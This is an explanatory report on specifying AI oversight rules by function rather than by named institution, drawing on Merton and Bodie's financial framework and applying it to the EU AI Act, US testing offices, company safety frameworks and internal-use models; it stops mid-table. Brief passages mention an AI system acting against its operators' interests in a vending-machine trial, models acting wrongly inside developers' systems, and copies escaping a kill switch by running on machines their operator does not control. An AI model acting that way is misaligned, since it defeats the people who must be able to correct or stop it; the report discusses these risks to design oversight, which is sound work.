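# Specifying AI governance by function rather than by current institution

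## Functions and institutions in financial economics

Specifying AI governance by function means writing each rule around a task that oversight must accomplish, while leaving open which firm, agency or technique performs it. Rules for artificial intelligence often name a kind of company, a particular regulator or a quantity of computing power instead, and they work less well once that arrangement changes. Financial regulators faced the same problem decades ago, and in 1995 the economists Robert C. Merton and Zvi Bodie proposed a way around it.

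Here, a function is a job described without saying who does it or how. An institution is whatever firm, agency, market, legal form or procedure does the job at a given time. Institutions with the same name can perform different functions. An American bank of the 1990s, for example, did very different work from an American bank of 1925 or a German bank of the 1990s.

### Two premises and six functions

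Merton and Bodie's *A Conceptual Framework for Analyzing the Financial System* rests on two premises. The first is that "Financial functions are more stable than financial institutions", meaning that functions change less over time and vary less across countries. The second is that "Institutional form follows function", meaning that "innovation and competition among institutions ultimately result in greater efficiency" in performing those functions.

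Their support for the first premise is mostly historical. Sumerians recorded credit for farming around 3000 BC, Genoa had banks in the 12th century, and traders in Amsterdam used something close to modern futures contracts in the 1600s. People borrowed and invested throughout this time, but the ways they did so kept changing.

The second premise is based on an argument about cost. Setting up a new product or market is expensive, but cheaper computing and telecommunications reduce the gain needed to justify it. Merton and Bodie therefore expected institutions, including regulatory bodies, to change more often and more drastically in future. But the premise is about market competition, so it is less clear that it holds for public oversight, where agencies seldom compete.

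They then list six functions that any financial system performs:

1. Clearing and settling payments, so that people can trade. Banks do this with cheques and wire transfers, but by the 1990s AT&T and General Motors offered credit cards as well.
2. Pooling money for undertakings too big for one saver, and dividing ownership into pieces small enough for one saver to buy.
3. Moving resources through time, across borders and between industries, as a pension fund does.
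4. Managing risk, whether by insurance, diversification or hedging.
5. Supplying prices that help people coordinate decisions they make separately. The price of an option, for example, lets an observer infer how much traders expect the underlying asset to fluctuate.
6. Dealing with the incentive problems that arise when one party to a bargain knows more than the other, or acts on the other's behalf.

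Lending is not on the list, because Merton and Bodie think it contains two functions. They write the relation as an identity:

Risky loan + loan guarantee = default-free loan

A risky loan plus a guarantee equals a default-free loan, so a risky loan equals a default-free loan minus a guarantee. Anyone who lends to a borrower who might not repay is therefore both moving money through time (function 3) and insuring the borrower's promise (function 4). The guarantee is a small part of a top-rated bond and a large part of a junk bond. A single familiar activity, such as lending, may thus combine jobs that different organisations could do separately.

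Merton and Bodie list six functions, but other lists are possible. Other economists of the period counted "providing liquidity" as a core function, whereas Merton and Bodie split it between payments and incentive problems. They say the choice among such lists depends on how useful each is for analysis.

### Eleven ways to hold the same position

Their best-known example concerns a levered position, meaning an investment made partly with borrowed money, in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. They count eleven ways to take one:

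1. Buy the shares individually on margin, with the broker lending part of the price.
2. Buy into an index fund with a bank loan.
3. Buy futures on the index. These are standard exchange-traded contracts that fix a price now for settlement later.
4. Sign a forward contract, the privately negotiated ("over-the-counter") relative of a future.
5. Enter a swap, collecting the index's return and paying a floating interest rate in exchange.
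6. Buy call options and sell put options on an exchange. Together they give roughly the gains and losses of a forward contract.
7. Do the same with privately negotiated options.
8. Buy a note whose payout follows the index, and finance it with a repurchase agreement, a short-term loan secured on the note.
9. Buy a bank certificate of deposit with payments tied to the index.
10. Buy a unit trust that holds the index on margin, or buy only the slice of it that captures the rise in price.
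11. Borrow to buy an annuity whose return follows the index.

A hypothetical example shows why buying shares on margin, entering a swap and buying futures count as serving the same function. Suppose an investor has $50,000 and wants the gains and losses on $100,000 of shares. Interest is 4%, the shares rise 10% over the year, and there are no dividends. On margin, the investor gains $10,000 on the shares and pays $2,000 in interest on the borrowed half, which leaves $8,000. With a swap, the investor collects $10,000, pays $4,000 in interest on the full $100,000, and earns $2,000 on the original $50,000, which stays in the bank. The total is again $8,000. With futures, the agreed price is $104,000, because the seller has to finance the shares for a year. The contract settles at $110,000 for a gain of $6,000, and the $2,000 in bank interest brings the total to $8,000. In practice, fees, taxes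 and the risk that the other party defaults will make these results differ slightly.

In the United States, these trades involve six kinds of institution: brokers, mutual funds, investment banks, commercial banks, insurance companies and exchanges. Five sets of regulators oversee them: the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the Federal Reserve Board, the Comptroller of the Currency and the state insurance commissions. If one regulator tightens the limit on what brokers may lend, an investor who hits the limit can get the same exposure through a swap dealer or a futures exchange, under a different regulator. Merton and Bodie conclude that regulating only two or three of the eleven ways to get this exposure will not be effective.

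Regulating one product but not another that serves the same function can also do harm. Before swaps became common, two companies that wanted to exchange interest payments made each other parallel loans, and each stood to lose the whole principal plus interest if the other failed. Companies in a swap do not exchange principal, so each can lose only the difference between the two interest payments. A rule that required collateral for privately negotiated derivatives but not for loans might therefore push companies back to parallel loans. This could increase the risk to the financial system even if the rule made derivatives safer.

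Agencies organised by type of firm can also miss equivalent products sold by other types of firm. For example, specialised insurers sell guarantees on municipal bonds. An options exchange could offer investors equivalent protection by listing put options on those bonds, which let the holder sell them at a fixed price. Insurance regulators would have no authority over the exchange, because it is not an insurance company and its options are not insurance policies.

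### The savings and loans

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, were specialised American lenders that developed in the first half of the 20th century. According to Merton and Bodie, they came to perform two functions. They gave home-owners long-term, fixed-rate mortgages, and they gave small savers a safe place for money they could withdraw at short notice. Nothing required the same firm to do both, and the combination was awkward because a rise in interest rates increased what a thrift paid its depositors but not what it earned on its old mortgages.

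When the thrifts got into trouble in the 1970s and 1980s, the government focused on making them healthy again. Merton and Bodie find that policy hard to explain unless preserving the existing institutions was itself a primary aim. During the costly rescue, others took over the thrifts' two jobs, taking in household savings and financing home loans. Money-market mutual funds competed for the savings. Financial firms began to package mortgages into tradable securities, ostensibly to help the thrifts. This created a national mortgage market in which pension funds and mutual funds could finance home loans directly. Investment banks and mortgage brokers then competed for the fees on arranging and servicing the loans.

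Homeowners still got mortgages and savers still had somewhere to put their money. A policymaker who had started with these two functions would have seen that they were in less danger than the thrifts. This judgment relies on hindsight, and it does not account for what a disorderly collapse of the thrifts would have cost depositors in the meantime.

### Functional regulation and the order of work

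Functional regulation treats all providers that do the same thing alike, whatever kind of organisation they are. Merton and Bodie propose taking the functions as given and asking which institutions would perform them best. They contrast this with the usual practice, in which regulators take existing institutions as given and try to help them survive and flourish.

Proponents of regulating finance by function claim several advantages for it. Consistent treatment leaves less room for rent-seeking, in which firms make money from favourable rules instead of useful work, and for regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Firms can also change their form without legislators having to rewrite the rules and reorganise the agencies at the same time. And if equivalent transactions face equivalent rules, nobody gains by switching from one to another just to escape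 a requirement.

Merton and Bodie's proposal for bank deposits is an example of a rule specified by function. They consider five common reasons for government deposit insurance, such as preventing bank runs and giving small savers a safe investment, and judge that only one, the efficiency of the payments system, requires it. Without insurance, a shopkeeper who accepts a cheque would have to worry about the bank's solvency as well as the customer's balance. They suggest a single condition, that whoever offers insured deposits must back them fully with the equivalent of US Treasury bills. A mutual fund that held the collateral and filed the same reports could offer insured deposits on the same terms as a bank. Because the condition applies to the promise made to the depositor, it would still apply if banks no longer existed as a category.

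They acknowledge that this is difficult. Comprehensive rules are hard to carry out, dealing with many kinds of provider complicates the regulator's job, and effective regulation would need a new branch of accounting that records risks as well as values. They also worry that a single regulator for everyone who performs a function could itself become a point of failure. In practice, financial law still mixes functional and institutional regulation. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that it regulates activities, but most of it also requires the firm to obtain authorisation first.

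Another, more mundane objection is that people find abstractions hard to work with. A former employee of the mortgage company Freddie Mac, writing for Econlib (2008), recalled that the firm tried to build computer systems around its most stable concepts instead of its departments. This proved too difficult, and the company was left with systems that could not exchange data properly. The writer doubted that Washington, where agencies fight over jurisdictions defined by type of firm, would do better.

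For anyone who wants to try, Merton and Bodie give an order of work, which they state for pension systems:

1. Describe the functions that the system serves.
2. Find out who performs them now, and how.
3. Compare the arrangements that other countries use, or that people used at other times.
4. Look for a new arrangement, or a new combination of old ones, that would perform the functions better in local conditions.

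Pensions show why the function has to be described first. In 1992 the Italian state pension replaced more than 70% of final salary for workers on both low and middle incomes, and 5% of the labour force had a private plan. In Australia the state replaced between 11% and 28%, while compulsory employer schemes covered 92% of workers. In much of the world the extended family supports people in old age without a formal scheme. Someone who compared only "pension funds" would conclude that Italy hardly provided for old age.

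### What the 2004 paper added

The 1995 text covers functions in much more detail than why a given institution ends up performing one. Merton and Bodie (2004) tried to fill this gap in *The Design of Financial Systems*. They treat functions as fixed and try to explain the institutional structure, which includes firms, markets, products, accounting systems and regulatory rules. Regulatory rules are therefore among the things that change.

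The explanation starts from an idealised market with rational traders and no transaction costs, where it makes no difference who performs a function. In real markets, transactions cost money and people make systematic mistakes. According to this account, institutions develop to offset these costs and mistakes.

One of their examples is life insurance. Suppose the fair price of a policy is $20 a year for each $10,000 of cover, but people underestimate how long they will live and would pay $40. The first insurers make large profits, until rivals study the mortality data and undercut them, bringing the price down to near $20. Buyers still underestimate how long they will live, but competition keeps the mistake from raising the price much. A more everyday example is the investment committee, which a firm might set up because its analysts are each too optimistic about the shares they follow. The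 committee's procedure corrects for this optimism without changing the analysts themselves.

A government body, a private company or a family might perform any given function, and Merton and Bodie doubt that there is "one best way" to perform it. The right choice depends on a country's population, history, politics and technology, and changes as they do. Merton and Bodie also recommend keeping several ways of performing the same function available.

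The argument is weakest where it assumes that competition corrects errors. In the insurance example, competition does so only because new firms can enter freely and anyone can check the mortality figures. The American policy organisation Demos objects to the view, held by Merton among others, that financial innovation serves the public good by definition. It calls this view biased and notes that Merton was closely involved in Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that failed. It also quotes the economist Paul Krugman's complaint that firms sold the new securities of the 2000s on false pretences. The securities he listed included mortgage-backed securities, which were descendants of the instruments that had replaced the thrifts.

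The 2008 crisis weakens the second premise, at least as a forecast that new institutions will do the job better, but I don't think it weakens the first.

Paech (2026), in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, puts the shadow-banking sector at about $60 trillion before the financial crisis and says it performed bank-like functions almost entirely out of regulators' sight. These functions had moved to institutions that the rules for banks did not cover, which is the problem Merton and Bodie had warned about.

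### From finance to AI

No published work appears to apply Merton and Bodie's framework to the oversight of AI. The closest is Paech, who draws lessons for the digital economy from financial regulation. He argues that rules should follow economic substance, so that activities with the same function and risks are treated the same, whatever their name or technology. Regulators could then close gaps by administrative means without waiting for new legislation. The CFA Institute (2026), an association of investment professionals, argues similarly about AI in British retail finance.

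Other papers arrive at lists of functions in different ways. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) sets out governance functions that the world might need, finds that existing bodies perform only a few of them, and outlines four model institutions to fill the gaps. This sequence is close to the one described above. *Governance by Design* (2026) takes its checklist of sixteen institutions for societies of AI agents from the sociology of Talcott Parsons, and states that the need for all sixteen is a design recommendation, not an empirically proven claim.

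When AI governance proposals borrow from finance, they most often borrow an institution. The Cato Institute (2026) reports that AI companies and lawmakers have rallied behind a "FINRA for AI", named after the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates the American securities sector under federal oversight. Merton and Bodie would first ask what functions such a body is meant to perform.

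Applying that question to AI requires defining a few terms. A model is the trained part of an AI product. It is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has adjusted until the model gives useful outputs. A system is what people use, and it combines one or more models with an interface, instructions, tools and filters. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count models and systems as general-purpose AI if they can perform a wide variety of tasks.

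The developer is the organisation that trains a model or substantially changes it, and the deployer is the one that puts a system built on the model into use. If a company trains a language model and a hospital runs a note-taking assistant based on it, the company is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. One firm can be both. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, may have thousands of deployers unknown to its developer, and some of them will change the model enough to become developers themselves.

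A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and is used as a unit of computing work. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

A trigger is the condition that brings a legal duty into force, and the duty-holder is the person or organisation that must then act. Suppose a rule required any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to send its safety tests to a named agency before release. The trigger is the amount of computing, and the duty-holder is the developer. If we read this rule as Merton and Bodie read financial ones, its function is to let someone outside the company find out whether a model is dangerous before people depend on it. The compute threshold, the agency and the moment of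 "release" are all institutions in their sense, and any of them could change while the function stayed the same.

One could accept all this about models and still want rules to name an institution. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that rules should target corporate entities, because frontier AI changes too fast for thresholds based on a model's characteristics, and the concept of a corporate entity is less likely to become outdated.

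## Finding AI rules that have gone out of date

A rule that names an institution works as long as that institution keeps doing the same job. Some institutions last for decades, so it makes sense to check whether a rule has gone out of date before rewording it. A rule is stale when it is still in force but no longer covers the conduct its drafters meant it to cover, because the arrangement it names has changed.

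Asking four questions will uncover most out-of-date rules. The questions are this report's adaptation of the first two steps in Merton and Bodie's method, which are to describe the functions and then find out who performs them now.

1. What conduct did lawmakers write the rule for? Preambles, committee reports and speeches from the time usually give the answer. It should be possible to state it without naming an organisation or a technique.
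2. Which arrangement does the text name? This could be a kind of firm, an agency, a document or a moment such as a product's release.
3. Has that arrangement changed?
4. Does the rule still reach the conduct?

The banking rules in force before 2008 had gone out of date because much of the business they were meant to govern had moved to shadow banks, which they mostly didn't cover. If they had still covered that business, they would have been old but not out of date.

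Rules also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with age, and these need different remedies:

| What happened | How to recognise it | What would fix it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rule went stale | The text is in force and unchanged, but the conduct now happens outside it | A trigger or duty-holder defined by the conduct |
| A government repealed it | The conduct and the named arrangement may be just as they were | Political agreement, or a legal form that is harder to undo |
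| A legislature postponed it | The text stands, with a later start date | Whatever was missing, such as standards or staff |
| It was badly drafted | It missed the conduct on the day it was adopted | A better text, functional or not |

Counting all four as staleness overstates the case for functional wording. This is a danger in American AI policy, where much of the change has been political. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) describes leaders switching between promoting AI, leaving the industry to regulate itself, and demanding strict approval before release.

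### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. A legislative briefing from the period, *Artificial intelligence act*, describes the framework as focused on "the specific utilisation of AI systems". The Act bans a few uses and puts heavy duties on others, which it classes as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, or if its provider (roughly, the developer) intends it for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice.

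This does not suit a language model that can write a poem or rank job applicants. The member states' governments noticed the problem within months. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a compromise text from that November, exempted general-purpose systems. They would count as having no intended purpose, and selling or using one would not trigger any of the Act's requirements. Negotiators later added a chapter of duties for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline from its research service.

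This first gap looks more like bad drafting than ageing. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, since 2020, so the proposal already missed a product on the market. Lawmakers closed the gap before the Act became law in 2024 by adding a second category, but whether a system counts as high-risk still depends on its intended purpose.

AI agents are a better candidate for staleness. These are systems that take actions of their own towards a complex goal, with little human supervision. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, went through the Act to see how it would handle them. Theirs is a legal analysis, so it is evidence about what the text requires and not about how much harm agents have done. They conclude that most agents do fall within the Act's scope, and that the trouble is one of "fit". They find it in several places:

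- **Classification.** It may be unclear whether an agent is high-risk. An agent that trains a company's staff on the job might or might not count as educational. One that analyses leases might become high-risk once someone uses it in a lawsuit.
- **Performance.** High-risk systems must be accurate, robust and consistent. Accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with, and an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has no such answer.
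- **Human control.** Providers must make it possible for a person to halt the system "in a safe state". An agent that has already taken an irreversible step may have no safe state to return to. Providers must also specify oversight measures, but the Act does not clearly oblige deployers to carry them out.
- **Missing parties.** Agents rely on outside tools, and the companies that make these are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act.
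- **Timing.** Most reporting happens before a system reaches the market, whereas an agent's risks depend on the tools and permissions it receives afterwards.

Gardhouse and colleagues open with an experiment that illustrates the performance problem. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for a month. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock sensibly, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked, and offered to deliver products in person wearing a blazer. A test that marked individual answers right or wrong would probably have missed most of this.

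Interpretation can close some of the gap. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms, and a bare disclaimer would not be enough. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the drafts extend the same principle to linked agents whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. AI uses were also hard to classify before agents. In a 2023 study cited by Gardhouse and colleagues, experts examined 106 uses of AI and could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them, though they were working from a draft of the law.

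The high-risk duties, which were due to apply on 2 August 2026, have also been late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. According to its preamble, this was mainly because technical standards were not ready and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The European Parliament records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026.

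This is postponement, since neither reason concerns agents. But it makes the ageing problem worse, because duties that the Commission designed in early 2021 will first apply more than six and a half years later. Strictly speaking, they cannot be out of date before they bind anyone, but they could be out of date on the day they first apply.

The Act's history offers some evidence that wording by function would have helped in part. The 2021 compromise text would have supplemented the definition of an AI system with a list of techniques, which the Commission would update from time to time. The final definition omits the list and describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, with varying levels of autonomy. This definition covers most agents without amendment.

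In another example, the Digital Omnibus bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this, but also systems for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and whose providers lack reasonable safeguards, so a provider cannot escape it by declaring a different purpose. Under the same regulation, however, a component now has a "safety function" only if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, though a separate part of the definition still covers components whose failure would endanger people. A rule that uses the word "function" is therefore not necessarily functional in Merton and Bodie's sense.

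A functional version of the high-risk trigger might cover any system whose output largely decides whether a person gets a job, whatever the provider intended. This would include a general-purpose agent used for hiring. But providers would have less certainty about their duties, because they know a system's intended purpose before launch, while its actual use may not become clear until much later. Rewording the trigger would not solve the human control problem, because nobody yet has a reliable way to reverse what an agent has done. Guidance on agents is also at an early stage. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Act's Advisory Forum was still discussing agents as a possible subject for its work.

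### Renamed offices and a revoked order

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the federal government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order was repealed because the government had changed its mind, not because the companies or models had changed in a way that defeated it. Its legal form, which is also an institution, mattered more than its wording. Describing every duty by function would not have made the order harder to revoke, but a statute would have been harder to undo.

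The offices that test AI models had a more complicated history. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and said that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and not on bias or freedom of speech. The American office has had three names:

- It began as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department.
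- In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the change.
- By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

People disagreed about what the first renaming meant. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie's reading was reasonable at the time, because the office stayed inside NIST and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main government contact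 for testing and collaborative research.

Later events fit Carvao's reading better. In July 2026 the director resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST took over temporarily. In October Reuters relayed a report in *The Information* that three senior officials would move to the White House. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), by November the office had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House. None of this proves that the office has stopped testing models.

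If Congress had passed a law in early 2025 telling developers to send their test results to the US AI Safety Institute, the office's later name changes would have caused some confusion but little lasting harm, since a clause about successor bodies can deal with them. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* carries the same small risk because it proposes strengthening CAISI as the "primary institution for frontier AI safety" in the federal government. Khan's (2026) commentary, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, dates the proposal to 2 June 2026, about four months before Reuters was using a new name for the office.

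The change in what the office does is more serious. Developers could fully obey the imagined law by sending the office every result, while nobody outside the government learned anything from them. If the law's function was to inform the public about dangerous models, it would be out of date even though the office still existed. Functional wording would have helped somewhat. If the law required a body independent of the developer to carry out an assessment and publish its findings, a court or a congressional committee would have a standard for judging the office. But the law could not make an administration appoint a director or hire anyone to do the tests.

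### Safety policies that companies can rewrite

Before there were laws on AI safety, large developers made their main safety commitments in their own policies. In these policies, a company lists the dangerous abilities it will test for and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how such a commitment can change. Under the December 2023 version, the company would deploy a model only if, after safeguards, it scored "medium" or lower in each of four risk categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI published a new version that removed persuasion from the tracked categories and left that risk to its usage policies and its rules for model behaviour. The new version also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system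 without comparable safeguards, under conditions that included publicly acknowledging the adjustment.

Some of these edits may have been improvements. The 2025 version also made AI self-improvement a separate tracked category. A policy that nobody could revise would go out of date, but oversight is difficult when the company that makes the promise also decides when to change it.

Judged by the four questions, the 2023 commitment on persuasion had not gone out of date. Models could still persuade people in 2025, and OpenAI still had a framework. The company withdrew the commitment, so this case is closest to repeal. Functional wording would not have helped, because the commitment was already fairly functional in that it named a danger without specifying the technique that might produce it.

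Putting someone other than the company in charge of the text would help more, and the law has begun to do this. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* counts three American states that have passed laws on frontier safety frameworks. California's law requires large developers to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models must send their frameworks and updates to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming them.

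These laws and codes still leave much of their content to the companies. The European code lets developers choose measures they consider "appropriate" and justify the choice. Gardhouse and colleagues think this makes the code adaptable but harder to enforce. A law that requires a company to follow its own framework refers to something the company can change, so the company could narrow the framework and still comply fully.

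### Models used only inside the developer

Many AI duties begin when a model becomes available to the public. The amended text of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". In 2021, the Council of the European Union also proposed excluding systems used solely for research and development.

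Applying rules at release made sense for most products, which can hurt customers only once customers have them. It makes less sense for a model that its developer uses for AI research months before release, or never releases. Such a model could be stolen, act wrongly inside the company's own systems, or speed up the development of its successors without outsiders knowing. ARI proposes that a handful of leading developers be required to tell the federal government, regularly and confidentially, how far they have automated their AI research, without waiting for a release.

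American officials have nevertheless focused on release. In June 2026, according to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the federal government in effect limited how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Delaying a release protects the public from misuse by customers, but it does not by itself stop the developer from using the model.

Duties tied to a model's release are partly out of date by the four questions. Lawmakers wanted someone to examine a powerful model before it could do damage, and they chose release as the deadline because that was when damage could start. Some models can now do damage before release. The EU Act partly addresses this by requiring developers to notify the AI Office when they expect a model in training to cross the threshold for "systemic risk", which depends mainly on training compute. However, the full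 report on the model's risks and safeguards is due only by the time the model reaches the market. The Act's preamble also indicates that the duties should not apply to a developer's purely internal use of its own model, unless that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights.

Functional wording would have helped more here than in the other three cases, and California's 2025 frontier AI law is already an example of it. The law requires the largest developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments. These duties apply whether or not they release the model to the public.

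The drawback is that internal use is harder to observe than release, which happens publicly on a known date. Internal use starts gradually, as researchers try out half-trained versions, and a regulator may have to rely on the company to say when it became substantial. A rule that applied from the first internal use of any kind would also cover university laboratories running small experiments. One compromise is to keep release as a final deadline and add an earlier trigger, such as the first time a model does sustained work for its developer beyond testing.

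### A named office that has lasted

The EU Act also contains a rule that names an institution and so far still covers the conduct it was written for. It gives the AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024, the job of supervising general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Digital Omnibus expanded the office's role in enforcement. When the same company develops both a general-purpose model and a system built on it, the AI Office now supervises the system too, with some of the powers of national market authorities. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents.

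The AI Office has had only about two years in which to fail, and its resources are thin. It had 125 staff across six units in late 2025, while METR, a private organisation that evaluates mainly the risks of AI agents, had 30 for that work alone. The office has also benefited from careful drafting, because the Act defines it as a "function" of the Commission and provides that any reference to the office means the Commission. If the Commission renamed or reorganised the office, the duties would stay with the Commission. An American law that named NIST instead of the institute inside it would similarly have survived both changes of name.

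The phrase "intended purpose" mentions no firm, agency or technology, yet it has gone out of date faster than references to the AI Office. This gives some support to the view that rules should name stable entities.

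## Drawing up the list of functions AI oversight must perform

To keep a rule current, a drafter therefore has to describe the right functions and check that none is missing, not just leave out the names of firms, agencies and technologies.

### From a harm to a function

In *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen divide every law, binding or not, into a function, the mechanisms that fulfil it, and the body that operates those mechanisms. Draft rules usually mix the three. A drafter can separate them in three steps. Neither this paper nor Merton and Bodie sets out these steps, but they build on the paper's division and on Merton and Bodie's advice to describe functions first.

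1. Name the harm.
2. Ask what someone would have to know or do to prevent it, or to repair it afterwards.
3. Strike out every named body and technique.

Suppose lawmakers fear that a model could help an untrained person build a biological weapon. Their first draft reads: "The Center for AI Standards and Innovation shall red-team every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP before its release." (To red-team a system is to attack it to find its weaknesses.) The drafter strikes out the Center, the red-teaming, the FLOP figure and the release. The remaining requirement is that someone must find out whether a model gives dangerous help before a person who would misuse it can get hold of it. This version also covers a model stolen before release, which the first draft missed.

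The second step usually produces more than one function. Knowing that a model is dangerous doesn't prevent an attack unless somebody can restrict the model. If an attack happens anyway, somebody has to hear about it in time to stop the next one, and the victims need someone to pay for their losses.

The same steps help when several rules address one harm in different words. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined 101 laws, codes, strategies and bills from places where nobody develops the most advanced models. They found four treatments of loss of control, the risk that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. Ethics documents from the United Arab Emirates rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people. The Australian state of New South Wales lists limits on self-replication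 and real-time kill switches. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's code of practice includes a commitment not to proceed. Setting aside the techniques, all four describe roughly the same function, which is that people must be able to stop a system that acts against their wishes.

### Three tests for each entry

A list drawn up this way will still contain mistakes. Three tests, again an adaptation and not a published method, catch most of them.

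**Would a harm go unchecked without this function?** Combining incident reports from different developers passes this test. Schwab and colleagues found that every reporting duty in their sample covers only what a single organisation itself controls, and that no instrument creates a body to combine the reports. If the same fault appeared in five companies' models, nobody would be responsible for noticing. Wallach and colleagues propose an annual report on the state of AI to build public trust. It may well be useful, but it fails the test because it is hard to name a harm that would go unchecked without it.

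**Could a different body perform it?** Checking developers' claims easily passes this test. Kenya's draft AI law would have a regulator accredit private auditors, while in Dubai's financial free zone a data protection commissioner oversees certification. "Strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation", which OpenAI has proposed, fails because the task would disappear if the center did. A function can pass even if only certain kinds of body could perform it. ARI would let private firms check whether a developer follows its safety framework, but only the government could judge whether the framework is good enough. That judgment passes because several public bodies could make it.

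**Would it still be needed if the technology changed?** Being able to stop a running system passes this test, but requiring a kill switch fails because a switch does little once copies of the system are running on computers its operator doesn't control. ARI uses similar reasoning in its proposal for disclosures about automated AI research. Congress would define broad categories of research work in the statute, and the regulator would set the subcategories and measurement rules, so that the disclosures still work after major changes in how companies build AI.

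The tests discourage vagueness as well as excessive detail. The function "managing AI risk" would still apply after any change of institution or technology, but nobody could tell whether it was missing. Schwab and colleagues used a sensible minimum for evaluation duties. They counted a provision only if it required an identified actor to measure or check something and specified what that was. They did not count a duty to hold yearly audits if it did not specify what the auditors should examine.

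### Why a thing exists and what it contributes

Sociologists have argued about the word "function" for more than a century, partly because it has two meanings. *How to Make a Functionalist Argument* (Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa, 2025) calls them proper functions and role functions. A thing's proper function explains why it is there, because the thing survived or spread by doing that job. Its role function is what it contributes to some larger system or goal, whatever its origin. Tightening a screw can be a knife's role function, but it isn't the proper function, because nobody makes knives for that purpose.

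A drafter listing oversight functions needs to use "function" in the role sense, meaning what a body does. Schwab and colleagues identified 144 bodies involved in governing general-purpose AI, and about four in five existed before they became involved with it. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates was not founded to oversee AI, but its guidance now calls for outside experts to review the cybersecurity of banks' AI suppliers every year. A drafter who asked only why each body was founded would leave the central bank out.

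Role functions depend on which goal the observer has in mind. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa point out that the heart's thumping contributes nothing to circulation but helps a doctor make a diagnosis. Similarly, two drafters worried about different harms can look at the same agency and correctly list different functions for it, so drafters have to start from a named harm when they derive the list.

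History matters more for finding stale rules, but even there, what a rule was intended to do can differ from what it does. Sociologists speak of phantom functions when a thing cannot do what people intend it to do, like an amulet against ghosts. Legal bans can work, but of the 39 absolute prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, 27 name no way of detecting a breach. The existence of a ban is therefore weak evidence that anyone is preventing the conduct.

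The idea that different bodies can do the same job also comes from sociology. Robert K. Merton, father of the economist Robert C. Merton, criticised colleagues who treated each part of a society as irreplaceable, and argued that other structures could meet the same need. The younger Merton and Bodie describe their approach as similar in spirit to his.

### Three lists compared

Lists of oversight functions differ because they serve different purposes. ARI was designing a federal law for a handful of American developers and named three functions: standards, assurance and transparency. Schwab and colleagues wanted to compare existing rules and coded four areas. Wallach and colleagues asked what the world could do without a treaty and listed ten functions, including some that concern the benefits of AI more than its dangers, such as wider access to useful technology.

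| Job | ARI | Schwab and colleagues | Wallach and colleagues |
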